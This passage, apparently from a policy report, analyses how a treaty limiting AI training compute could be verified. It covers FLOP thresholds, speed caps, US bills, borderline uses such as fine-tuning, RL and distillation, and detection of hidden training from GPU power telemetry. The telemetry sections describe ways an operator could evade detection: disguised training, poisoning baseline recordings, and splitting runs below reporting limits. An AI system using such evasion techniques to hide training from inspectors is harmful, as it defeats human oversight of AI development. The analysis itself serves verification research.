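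Belfield, by contrast, describes the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold as one that was meant to rise, so that it would always cover only a handful of frontier systems. That makes sense for regulators who want to keep up with a growing industry without burdening smaller companies. It would fail as a pause, because developers could train larger models with less scrutiny while their algorithms also improved.

### Capping the speed of running models

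A limit on training does not restrict models that already exist. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would therefore cap both the computation used to train AI systems and the speed at which they run. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the most capable systems need huge amounts of computing power to train and to run. He thinks this computing power can be counted and audited with little ambiguity once there are good rules.

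More speed lets a system work through a problem faster, or lets more copies of it work at the same time. The 30-billion-parameter model from earlier needs about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to produce one token. Under a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the cluster figure mentioned above, it could in principle produce 1.7 billion tokens per second, enough for 17 million copies writing 100 tokens a second each. For a model that uses a trillion parameters per token, the figure would be 500,000 copies. Memory would keep the real numbers well below these. A cap at this level would mainly limit how many copies one operator could put to work on a single project, and would hardly affect someone talking to a chatbot.

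The cap's effect therefore depends heavily on what counts as one system. If it applied to each data centre, an operator could stay under it by dividing the copies among several sites and letting them exchange messages, which takes very little bandwidth. If it applied to everything a company runs, it would restrict popular services with millions of harmless users.

A second benefit of a speed cap is that it slows training. At 10²⁰ FLOP per second, a run the size of Grok 4's would take at least 58 days, which gives inspectors some time to notice it. Aguirre wants to enforce limits through the hardware, but Barnett and colleagues give that technology a low grade. For now, inspectors would have to enforce a speed cap by limiting how many chips are connected.

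### What the US bills would leave legal

Members of the US Congress put forward several relevant proposals in late 2026, none of which is law. The strictest is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would pause the development of advanced AI and outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, so its effect on existing models depends on whether they have those traits. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the act would criminalize today's AI. If that's correct, the act would be stricter than the MIRI draft, which lets people keep using existing models. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

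The other proposals are much closer to Belfield's approach. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three of them: the MONITOR Act, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

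The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a pause. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm other people. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start.

All three focus on models, and existing ones would presumably stay legal unless the regulator decided they were dangerous. This is roughly the reverse of the draft treaty, which restricts chips and new training but treats existing models as safe. Domestic laws like these also avoid the problem that makes the treaty so intrusive, since the US government doesn't have to prove anything to China to regulate American companies.

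### Where the positions part

The upper half of the table shows what each position would permit, and the lower half shows how each side would answer the questions on which the two disagree.

| | Chips off or removed | Monitored use (the 2025 draft) | Only the largest runs banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running existing models | Not on AI chips | Legal | Legal, perhaps with a cap on speed |
| Small training runs | Not on AI chips | Legal, with approval above 10²² FLOP | Legal |
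| Training at the scale of Grok 4 | Banned | Banned | Depends on the threshold |
| Non-AI work on AI chips | Banned | Legal if inspectors can confirm it | Legal |
| **Can inspectors tell permitted work from secret training?** | Not yet | Yes, if they are on site all the time | They only need to at the largest sites |
| **Is a longer warning worth losing the chips' work?** | Yes | Not clearly | No |
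| **Does the safety of past runs show that new ones of the same size are safe?** | No | No, because algorithms improve | Largely, if the threshold keeps up with algorithms |
| **What happens if algorithms keep improving?** | Less hardware is left to exploit them | The limits fail, so research has to stop too | The threshold has to fall |

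## Uses that are hard to classify: scientific simulation, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A rule on the use of AI chips can classify work by its purpose, its method, the amount of computation it uses, or whether it changes a model's parameters. The draft treaty uses all four tests in different places. The tests give the same result in easy cases, such as answering a chatbot user or pre-training a new frontier model. But for much of what people do with AI chips, whether the work is allowed depends on which test the inspectors apply.

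### Why simulation needs 64-bit arithmetic

A traditional simulation of the climate, a fluid or a molecule uses the equations of physics rather than a trained model. The software divides the system into many small pieces and uses the equations to move them all forward by a tiny time step, often millions of times. Scientists usually store each number in 64 bits, a format known as FP64 or double precision, which holds about 16 significant digits, compared with about three for the 16-bit format common in AI.

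Suppose a simulation stores an air temperature of 288.15 kelvin, and each step should add 0.001. In the standard 16-bit format, the numbers near 288 are 0.25 apart, so the chip stores the temperature as 288.25. When it adds 0.001, it rounds the result back to 288.25. After a thousand steps the air should be one degree warmer, but the stored temperature hasn't changed. In FP64, the numbers near 288 are less than a ten-trillionth of a degree apart, so the rounding error would be negligible.

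AI models can tolerate much lower numerical precision. The AI company Reflection released its 501-billion-parameter model Beam in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the 4-bit version takes up less than a third of the memory and keeps much of the original's ability.

Chip designers have been giving more of their limited silicon to low-precision units. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) notes that NVIDIA cut the 64-bit units on its B300 chip by more than 90% from the previous generation. The table uses peak speeds from two papers that disagree about whether this matters: *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) and *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026).

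| Chip | 64-bit speed (trillion FLOP per second) | 8-bit speed (trillion FLOP per second) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | 78.6 | 5,000 | 64 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 40 | 4,500 | 113 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 1.3 | 5,000 | 3,800 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 33 | 17,500 | 530 |

AMD is moving the same way. Its MI455X manages only 5 trillion 64-bit operations per second.

### Simulation on low-precision units

Software can build 64-bit results from low-precision ones. The best-known technique, the Ozaki scheme, works a bit like long multiplication. To multiply 47 by 36, you can do four easier multiplications (40 × 30, 40 × 6, 7 × 30 and 7 × 6) and add the results. The original version cuts each 64-bit number into seven or eight short pieces, multiplies the pieces on the fast 8-bit units, and adds the products.

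*Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (2025) describes another approach, in which a solver does most of the work on the low-precision units. It finds a rough answer there, calculates the error in 64-bit arithmetic, corrects the answer, and repeats. Some simulations don't need the full 64 bits. The European weather centre ECMWF, for example, has run its main forecasts mostly in 32-bit arithmetic since 2021.

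Satoshi Matsuoka, who directs the RIKEN Center for Computational Science in Japan, thinks 8-bit units could do most of the matrix work in simulation. Using a model, he calculates that emulating 64-bit arithmetic this way could raise a B300 from 1.3 trillion to at most about 135 trillion 64-bit operations per second, and a Rubin to at most 473 trillion. NVIDIA's own figure for emulation on Rubin is about 200 trillion. Matsuoka concedes that the three-dimensional Fourier transform, a common step in simulations, would still run several times slower than the chip's memory allows.

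Świrydowicz and colleagues, who all work at AMD, are much less optimistic. They profiled 47 workloads from 11 scientific programs and benchmarks and concluded that emulation suits less than 10% of scientific computing. Emulation helps when a program multiplies large, dense tables of numbers, but most simulation code does other things. On the B200 and MI355X, the main version they tested beat the native 64-bit units only for tables of at least 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. For the largest tables, it needed around three times as much memory. It also lost accuracy when the numbers in a table differed enormously in size.

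AMD has a commercial interest in 64-bit hardware, but its results are mostly measurements, while Matsuoka's are mostly projections. So for now, it seems safer to assume that most simulations still need real 64-bit units.

### What a rule on precision could separate

Inspectors could use the draft treaty's option of limiting numerical precision to lock a data centre's chips so that only the 64-bit units function. This would cut a B200's speed at AI arithmetic by more than 99%, but training software can still run in 64-bit arithmetic, though it wastes most of the digits. The lock would be a decent safeguard at a university but a poor one at the largest sites. At half of peak speed, 1,000 locked B200s would need about 19 months to do 10²⁴ operations, and 100,000 would need six days.

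A precision limit would be more effective on the B300, where 100,000 locked chips would need about six months. But it would also leave scientists with hardly any computing power, and they couldn't compensate with emulation, which runs on the 8-bit units that the inspectors would have disabled. If simulation moves to those units, as Matsuoka hopes, a precision limit will no longer separate it from AI.

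Numerical precision also does very little to distinguish training from inference. Reflection offers Beam in 8-bit form for inference, and the Chinese company MiniMax used 8-bit arithmetic to train its M2 model, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

A compute limit on training doesn't apply to simulation, because there is no model to train, so simulation has to be judged by its purpose. The operator has to convince inspectors that the program really is a simulation. Inspectors could look at the code or compare the chip's behaviour with known examples. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) included 65 runs of scientific software in the data for its training detector.

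An easier solution would be to run simulations on machines that are bad at AI and leave those machines unmonitored. Scher and Thiergart expect an agreement to exclude some chips and data centres from monitoring for this reason. The draft treaty is stricter and covers any hardware that people could effectively repurpose for AI. It includes "every supercomputer" among its examples of clusters that need monitoring.

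### Scientific models that are themselves trained

Researchers increasingly replace part of a simulation with a trained model. A weather model of this kind is trained on decades of weather data and then produces a forecast in minutes without solving the physical equations step by step. Making the forecast is inference, but building the model is training and so falls under the FLOP limits.

Three well-known models fall on different sides of those limits. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, for about 11 days on 128 TPUv3 cores. At top speed, those cores could do at most 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time. DeepMind trained the weather model GraphCast for about four weeks on 32 TPUv4 chips, which comes to 2.1 × 10²² FLOP at top speed and half that at a more realistic speed. EvolutionaryScale, a company that makes protein models, reported 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for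 the largest version of ESM3.

| Model | Training computation (FLOP) | A new model of the same size under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | Under 7.5 × 10²¹ | Legal with no report |
| GraphCast (2023) | 1–2 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| ESM3 (2024) | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Illegal without an exception |

The compute limit would ban training a new protein model like ESM3, which can't hold a general conversation, while a general language model trained with a tenth of the computation could get approval. An exception based on purpose would solve this. The one Scher and colleagues suggest for medical AI might cover a protein model. They don't name weather forecasting, but the technical body could add exceptions for other activities that its director considers safe.

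Projects would also have to use methods from an approved list, so a meteorological office with an unusual model design would have to get the design approved first. This is because a project with a harmless purpose can still produce a method that the treaty is supposed to suppress. Many protein models, for example, are transformers, like chatbots, so a more efficient way to train one could also work for the other.

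### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning repeats the training step from the first section on a smaller set of examples. Suppose a law firm fine-tunes the 30-billion-parameter model on 50,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this takes 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the amount that requires a report. Sixteen H100s at half speed would finish in about 20 minutes.

A popular method called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small add-on, or adapter. If W is one of the model's tables of parameters, the adapted model uses

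W + B × A

where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. With 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, W has 25 million parameters. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, they contain 80,000 numbers between them, or 0.3% as many. Only those 80,000 change during training.

LoRA saves a lot of memory but much less arithmetic. The forward pass still goes through the whole model, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The backward pass normally takes another 4. Half of that carries the error signal back through the layers, and the other half works out how each parameter should change. LoRA needs the first half but can skip nearly all of the second, so the total falls from 6 FLOP to about 4.

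That fits the figure in Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide based on research at Thinking Machines Lab, which found that LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation. *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small control models, where the forward pass took slightly more computation than usual and the backward pass took 43–50% less.

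A rule based on the share of parameters that change would treat LoRA as trivial, even though it can be about as effective as full fine-tuning. A rule based on FLOP would avoid this problem. The draft defines training as any process that optimises an AI's parameters, which should cover the adapter, although an operator might argue that the original model is unchanged and the adapter is only an accessory. Running the model with a finished adapter would be inference.

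The draft doesn't treat prompting as training, because a prompt doesn't change any parameters. Prompt tuning falls between prompting and fine-tuning. Software computes gradients in a backward pass, and an optimizer uses them to find a string of numbers that the model processes as if it were text. The model's own parameters don't change, but the result can work like a small fine-tune. Inspectors would need a ruling on whether those numbers count as parameters.

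A bigger gap is that the draft's definitions leave unclear whether to add up the compute from successive runs on the same model. A developer could fine-tune a model every week with slightly less than 10²² FLOP. After 11 weeks, it would have exceeded the 10²³ FLOP allowed for post-training without having filed a report. Compute is the right test for fine-tuning, but it only works if someone keeps a running total for each model.

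### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training data. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe a loop of four stages:

1. The model makes several attempts at each task in a batch, such as a set of maths problems. Researchers call these attempts rollouts.
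2. A checking program, or another AI model, scores each attempt.
3. Training software turns the scores into a gradient and updates the parameters.
4. The chips that generate attempts load the new parameters, and the loop starts again.

One common way to use the scores is to compare attempts at the same task:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If one of four attempts is correct, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the others get about −0.6 each. The update makes answers like the correct one more likely and answers like the others less likely. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

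Generating the attempts is ordinary inference, and it usually takes up most of the time. In their own tests, Gholipour and colleagues found that generation took 49% of each step on a standard workload and 58% when the model wrote longer chains of reasoning. Other measurements they cite range from about 70% to over 90%. On a task where another model did the scoring, *RollPacker* (2025) reports that generation took 71% of the time, scoring 7% and training 22%. That scoring is also inference, so inference took 78% of the time in total. *SortedRL* (2026) says that generation can use 70% of computing resources when answers run up to 16,000 tokens.

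Larger reinforcement learning systems often use separate chips for generating attempts (inference) and for training. The setup in *FlashNext-RL* (2026) has 24 chips for inference and 8 for training. Reflection's system for Beam reached 8,576 chips for inference and 1,920 for training, so about 82% of its chips were generating attempts.

Generation makes up a smaller share of the FLOP than of the time, because training on a token takes about three times as many FLOP as generating it. If the developer trains once on every token the model generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the total FLOP. It still takes much longer than training because the chips spend most of that time waiting for memory. In practice, generation's share of the FLOP is often higher, since developers discard some attempts and agents have to read a lot of text. During much of Beam's run, the model processed more new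 input than it wrote.

Counting the generation towards the limit therefore makes a modest difference in FLOP but a very large one in chips. The draft lists reinforcement learning as a type of training and covers the whole process that optimises the parameters, which on the natural reading includes generation.

Beam's run would have been illegal either way. It used about 10,500 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips over four weeks, which at top 16-bit speed would be about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning achieves between 1% and 20% of top speed, which puts the run between 6 × 10²³ and 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at least six times the draft's limit for post-training. The 1,920 training chips alone would have exceeded the limit even at 1% of top speed. The limit is meant to stop runs like this one, since Reflection found that Beam was still improving as it added computation.

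The 8,576 inference chips pose a harder problem because they never calculated a gradient. An inspector who looked only at them would see a model writing answers, just as it would for customers. The main difference from serving customers is that the model's parameters kept changing. In the *FlashNext-RL* system, the training machine sends new parameters to all 24 inference chips after every step. Checking whether parameters change would settle this case, but inspectors would have to check the chips that serve a model as well as those that train it. Limits on network traffic might also help if they were tight enough to slow down these updates.

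### Training data from an existing model

An operator could carry out a slow form of reinforcement learning in separate stages. It could spend months generating answers with an existing model, score them, keep the best, and fine-tune on them later. Each stage looks legal on its own, because the generation is inference, the scoring is inference or ordinary computing, and the fine-tuning could be small enough to need no report.

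*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (Sheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows how little training the last stage may need. The researchers ran reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps and saved everything the model wrote. They then fine-tuned the original model on the saved text, without telling it which answers were correct. Fine-tuning on text from the final step alone brought a model with 1.7 billion parameters within one percentage point of the full run on three benchmarks. On a set of logic puzzles, it reduced the gap with the full run from 71.9 points to 0.9.

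A smaller model needed more of the archive. It was still 5.2 points short on school maths problems with only the last batch, and 0.9 points short with the last 50. All of these models were tiny by frontier standards, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on a large one.

Somebody still has to do the original reinforcement learning run to train the model that writes the good answers, but those answers can then be moved as a text file. A developer that did the run before the treaty, or at a hidden site, could use the file to recreate much of the improvement at a declared site with very little computation. Sheng and colleagues also found that one model's saved text could be used to train another model.

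Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output, raises the same difficulty. Suppose a model that uses a trillion parameters per token generates the 55 billion tokens that the 30-billion-parameter model can train on without a report. Generating them takes 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, 11 times as much as the training, and would probably count as inference that the draft does not limit.

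Developers already do this on a large scale. Reflection's report says that Beam was trained partly on text from two specialised versions of itself. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude.

A compute limit on the final training run can't catch computation spent generating its training data, so the rule has to restrict the method. The draft lists data generation among the methods used to create frontier models, so inspectors could refuse a training run that relies on it. But developers don't have to show inspectors the training data for runs below 10²² FLOP. The technical body could close this gap by including the FLOP used to generate the data in the run's total, but it would need to know where every large dataset came from. Companies also generate text for many innocent reasons, and a file of good answers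 looks the same whether they plan to sell it or train on it.

### Small experiments and safety research

A limit on each run also says little about what many small runs can achieve together. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10% went to the final training runs of models it released. For MiniMax and another Chinese company, Z.ai, the shares were 23% and 12%. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. (These are shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so their share of FLOP is probably smaller.)

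A data centre with 10,000 H100s could run about 85 experiments a day just below the reporting threshold. Each would be legal under the compute rule, but together they could reveal how to train a much better model with the same amount of computation. The draft counts a large search over training settings as one run if it updates parameters, which would cover some of these experiments. Inspectors would have to rely on the research ban for the rest, which would require them to judge methods and intentions.

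Safety research poses the opposite problem, because the treaty depends on its success. The drafters suggest that restrictions might end once researchers have a multi-year record of solving problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Much of that research involves training. Researchers may want to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or train a bad habit into a small model and test whether they can remove it.

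Much of this would fit within the limits. With 10²² FLOP, a team could train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about a trillion tokens without asking permission. The limits allow much less training for the models people worry about most. For a model that uses a trillion parameters per token, 10²² FLOP covers about 1.7 billion tokens, and the 10²³ FLOP limit on post-training covers about 17 billion. That is plenty for ordinary fine-tuning but could be too little for long reinforcement learning runs.

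Exceptions for safety work would have to depend on the work's purpose, which is hard to judge from the computation. Reflection used reinforcement learning to make its model Beam safer, and the same branch of training also made Beam more helpful in conversation. The finished model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. A company could truthfully describe such a run as safety training even though it also improved the product.

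The draft names safety evaluations as a possible exception but not safety training, although its list of exceptions is open-ended and could include it. A new safety technique also wouldn't be on the list of approved methods, so researchers couldn't test it above 10²² FLOP until the technical body added it or granted an exception.

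## Recognising training from measurements on a single chip

To enforce a limit on training, inspectors need to know which chips are training, ideally without reading the operator's code. A chip's power draw or temperature reveals much less than the code does. Workload classification uses such measurements to work out whether a chip is training, running inference or doing non-AI work. Three studies tested it in 2026, and in all three the researchers also tried to disguise the training.

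### What training looks like on a power meter

A chip's power draw changes within milliseconds as its work changes. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded the power draw of individual chips ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 runs of serving a model to users. In training, the forward pass appears as a short stretch of high power. The backward pass, which needs more arithmetic, lasts longer and draws power less evenly. When the software occasionally saves a copy of the model, power drops almost to the level of an idle chip.

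The optimizer update is quieter than the forward and backward passes because it does little arithmetic but moves a lot of data. Suppose a chip is training a 14-billion-parameter model and stores every number in two bytes. For each parameter, a common type of optimizer reads the parameter, its gradient and two running averages, then writes back the parameter and the averages. That makes seven numbers, or 14 bytes:

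14 billion parameters × 14 bytes = 196 gigabytes

An H200, the H100's successor, can move 4.8 trillion bytes per second, so the update takes at least 41 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes only a few milliseconds. The arithmetic units spend the rest of the time waiting for memory, and the chip draws less power during the update, a step that inference doesn't have.

Inference can also make a chip's power use rise and fall regularly. Reading a prompt uses more power than generating an answer, and if a server always handles the same number of requests at once, many of them finish together and new prompts arrive together. A detector therefore can't just look for a repeating pattern. It can't rely on average power either, because under heavy load both training and inference reach the chip's power limit.

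Rahman and Tajdari argue that training can't be hidden completely because it takes about three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens. But a power meter doesn't measure how many tokens the chip has processed, and training on one million tokens could use about as much energy as inference on three million. Rahman and Tajdari also tried 286 ways of running non-training work on one type of chip, and in 101 of them the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic was in the range typical of training. Detectors therefore have to look at how the measurements change over time.

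### Detectors that learn from examples

The usual approach is to record many examples of training and other work, label them, and train a classifier to tell them apart. Rahman and Tajdari used a random forest of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree classifies the work by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the measurements, and the most common classification becomes the result.

The researchers used sensors built into NVIDIA's chips to take nine readings every second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They did this for 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

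The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of 30-second windows from runs it had not learned from. It missed 1.1% of the windows recorded during AI training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others. When one GPU model was left out of the examples it learned from, its accuracy on that model stayed above 99%.

The 98.2% includes disguised runs of kinds that the classifier had been trained on. A harder test is to leave a whole family of disguises out of the training examples and check whether the classifier still recognises it. Rahman and Tajdari did this for 20 families, and detection fell below 90% for five of them. Detection averaged 87% and 43% for the two families designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of the detector. It rose to 100% once those families were added to the training examples.

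So the classifier is very good at catching disguises the inspectors have thought of. But a government planning to cheat would presumably keep its best disguise secret, which makes the lower figures more relevant to a treaty.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, trained a similar classifier on measurements from an external probe, a coil clamped around the power cables of one H200. They sampled its signal about ten million times a second and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work. The recordings covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three kinds of training, plus 25 non-AI workloads.

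The classifier correctly labelled 97% of recordings from language models it had not seen before, while always guessing "training" would have scored 55%. Most of the useful signal was at low frequencies, and accuracy was still about 95% with only 38,000 readings a second. At a large site with probes on 100,000 chips and two bytes per reading, the lower rate would cut the data produced from 2 trillion bytes a second at the full rate to under 8 billion.

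Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of training under four disguises. When tested on a disguise it hadn't seen before, the classifier caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of them, but only 48–88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that looks for the dip in power during the optimizer update raised the 48–88% to 98–100%. The rule caused no extra false alarms on the recordings they used to set it, but it caused some on others.

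Disguising the training also slowed it by 28% to 69% in the models for which the paper reports a slowdown. At worst, a cheater would need about three times as many chips to finish in the same time. That might deter a company, but a government that badly wanted the model could probably afford it.

The inference recordings in this study cover only the reading of prompts. The models never generated answers, which is a large part of what a chatbot's chips do. We therefore can't infer from the 97% how often the classifier would be right about chips serving real users.

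### Built-in and external sensors

Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on the assumption that the operator can't alter the readings on the chip, replace them on their way to the inspectors, or tamper with the monitoring software. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, say that current commercial GPUs offer no trustworthy way to monitor their use. Whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters, and a better classifier won't fix that.

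Monfared and colleagues tested a method that can work even if inspectors trust neither the computer nor the chip. Inspectors send the chip puzzles and time the answers. A slow answer suggests that the chip is busy with something else. However, the method mostly shows how busy the chip is, not whether it is training.

Built-in power sensors also miss a lot. On the A100 and H100, the sensor samples power during only 25% of the running time, according to *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023). The H200's energy counter updates about ten times a second, according to *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026), so it would combine a 41-millisecond optimizer update with whatever came before and after it.

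Inspectors can own an external probe, and its readings don't pass through the operator's software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes such sensors as one of six ways to verify an agreement, with the big advantage that inspectors could add them to existing chips. Features built into the chips could eventually reveal more, but governments might have to replace chips that weren't secure enough.

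External sensors need a lot of preparation too. Someone has to manufacture and install them, and Baker and colleagues say that engineers still have to develop tamper-proof enclosures for the servers. Gargiulo and Kulp expect inspectors would probably have to be on site continuously.

Using the GPU's own sensors together with a power meter at the wall socket would be better than using either alone. In 49 of their tests, Rahman and Tajdari also measured the whole computer's power at the wall. Some disguises made the rest of the computer draw at least 100 watts more than during ordinary work, which the wall meter could detect but the GPU's sensors couldn't.

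Very fast probes raise a privacy problem, however. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical signals to recover the design and parameters of neural networks, and even text that users had typed. An operator could reasonably object to a foreign inspector's probe taking millions of readings a second. A much slower probe worked nearly as well, which may ease this concern, but nobody in these studies measured how much a slower probe would leak.

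### Comparing a chip with its permitted work

Inspectors could also learn what a chip's permitted work looks like and flag anything else. Scher and Thiergart proposed this method, the signature check. The operator runs its usual permitted workloads while inspectors with temporary access to the code confirm what is running and record the measurements. After that, the inspectors compare new measurements with the recordings and ask to see the code again only if something doesn't match.

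The operator could use harmless data during the recording. Scher and Thiergart expect the recording to look much the same whether a model answers questions about sport or cybersecurity. The inspectors would still learn commercial secrets from the code, so they might have to live on site for a while and have limited contact with their home country.

The recordings come from the same chips and software that the inspectors will monitor, whereas a classifier may have been built with data from quite different ones. The inspectors also don't have to guess how an operator might disguise training. To escape notice, hidden training has to look like one of the site's own permitted workloads, which is harder than just not looking like training.

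In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested the signature check with a current probe on one H200. This appears to be the first such test with an external sensor. The recordings total 23.4 hours and come from a small language model with 168 million parameters. The permitted activities were reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle.

The check works as follows:

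1. Software cuts the recording into five-second windows and describes the shape of the signal in each with 25 numbers.
2. A program called an isolation forest learns from the permitted windows alone. It splits them repeatedly at random values until each window is on its own. Unusual windows end up alone after fewer splits, which gives them a higher score.
3. Kimpson scores separate recordings of permitted work, made on another day, and sets the threshold so that 5% of those windows lie above it.
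4. During monitoring, a new window starts every second. An alarm begins when three out of five consecutive windows are above the threshold.

On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes, among permitted inference. The monitor detected all of them. An alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes began, and the median delay for the other 141 was 3 seconds. In 8.8 hours of permitted work, the monitor raised one false alarm.

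On earlier recordings, the check flagged at least 99.9% of windows for each of five groups of disguises. This can't be fairly compared with the classifiers' much weaker results, because Kimpson's disguises didn't include the one that had worked best against the two earlier detectors, and none of them was adapted to beat the signature check.

A classifier that Kimpson trained on recordings from the same chip did almost as well. It caught all 188 episodes too and raised no false alarms while the chip was idle, but it raised three in less than half an hour of inference.

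A classifier can do much worse on measurements from elsewhere. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their published recordings and tested it on the new ones. The version that learned from examples of disguised training labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The version without those examples made this mistake only 2.4% of the time, but completely missed one of three hidden runs. An inspector using a ready-made classifier wouldn't know which kind of mistake to expect.

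| | Classifier | Signature check |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from | Labelled examples of training and other work | Permitted work on the monitored chips |
| Meaning of an alarm | The chip seems to be training | The chip is doing something undeclared |
| A new disguise | May be missed if it is unlike the examples | Causes an alarm if it differs enough from permitted work |
| A new permitted workload | May be mistaken for training | Should cause alarms until inspectors record it |
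| What inspectors need | Examples of many disguises | Temporary access to code, and recordings they can trust |

An alarm from the signature check is a reason to investigate but doesn't show that anyone has broken the rules. When Kimpson ran undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. It also flagged a training run that threw away every update and so never changed the model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to ask questions but may have an innocent explanation.

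### When the recordings are wrong

The signature check can fail in two ways, and the much less dangerous one is a false alarm. When Kimpson limited the recordings to answer generation, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. This would be very annoying, but the inspectors would know at once that something was wrong.

In another test, the recordings of idle time were missing from step 2 but still included in step 3. The forest had been fitted without any idle time, so it gave those windows high scores, and the threshold rose above the scores of the hidden training. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms, which would look to an inspector like perfect compliance.

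An operator could cause the same failure deliberately by training while the inspectors are recording. Kimpson set the threshold from 340 windows of permitted work (less than half an hour of recordings), so 17 of them (5%) lay above it. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training (a minute and a half), they made up the top 5% of the scores and raised the threshold to their own level. One of the hidden runs could then no longer be detected at all.

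Inspectors can check for this by running some training themselves and seeing whether the monitor detects it. This is a good test, but training that is easy to detect won't always expose the problem. After Kimpson added the 18 windows, the monitor still caught over 99% of undisguised training. The training used in the test needs to resemble permitted work as closely as hidden training would, so inspectors need examples of disguised training, at least for testing the monitor.

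Inspectors also have to control how the recordings are made. Scher and Thiergart warn that, even with access to the code, inspectors may find it hard to confirm that it is what the chips are running. Kimpson points to a similar problem in nuclear arms control. Inspectors can check a warhead by comparing it with a template, but first they have to know that the template is a real warhead.

One visit wouldn't be enough, because a chip's measurements vary from day to day. When Kimpson used about four minutes of recordings from a single day, the check flagged 29% of windows of the same kind of work on other days. With recordings from several days, false alarms on answer generation fell to 0.6% of windows.

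### False alarms across 100,000 chips

One false alarm in 8.8 hours sounds excellent, but a large data centre has a lot of chips:

100,000 chips ÷ 8.8 hours ≈ 11,400 false alarms an hour

That's about three every second, far more than inspectors could investigate.

This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single false alarm, which came from an idle chip. The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and ran inference for only 28 minutes, during which there were no false alarms. With so little data, the true rate during inference could be as high as 6.3 false alarms an hour for each chip (the usual 95% upper limit when no events are observed is three divided by the observation time, here 3 ÷ 0.475 hours). A busy site with 100,000 chips could therefore have anywhere from almost no false alarms to 630,000 an hour.

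Much longer tests would show whether false alarms are rare enough. If inspectors wanted to be 95% confident of no more than one false alarm a day across the whole site, they would need about 7.2 million chip-hours of permitted work without an alarm. One chip would take over 800 years to complete those hours, but the whole site could do it in three days.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier has a similar problem. In their data, 97% of the windows it flagged were training, but more than half of their runs were training. At a site where 1,000 of 100,000 chips were secretly training, it would flag about 989 of those chips and 3,029 others in each 30-second window, so only about a quarter of its flags would be right.

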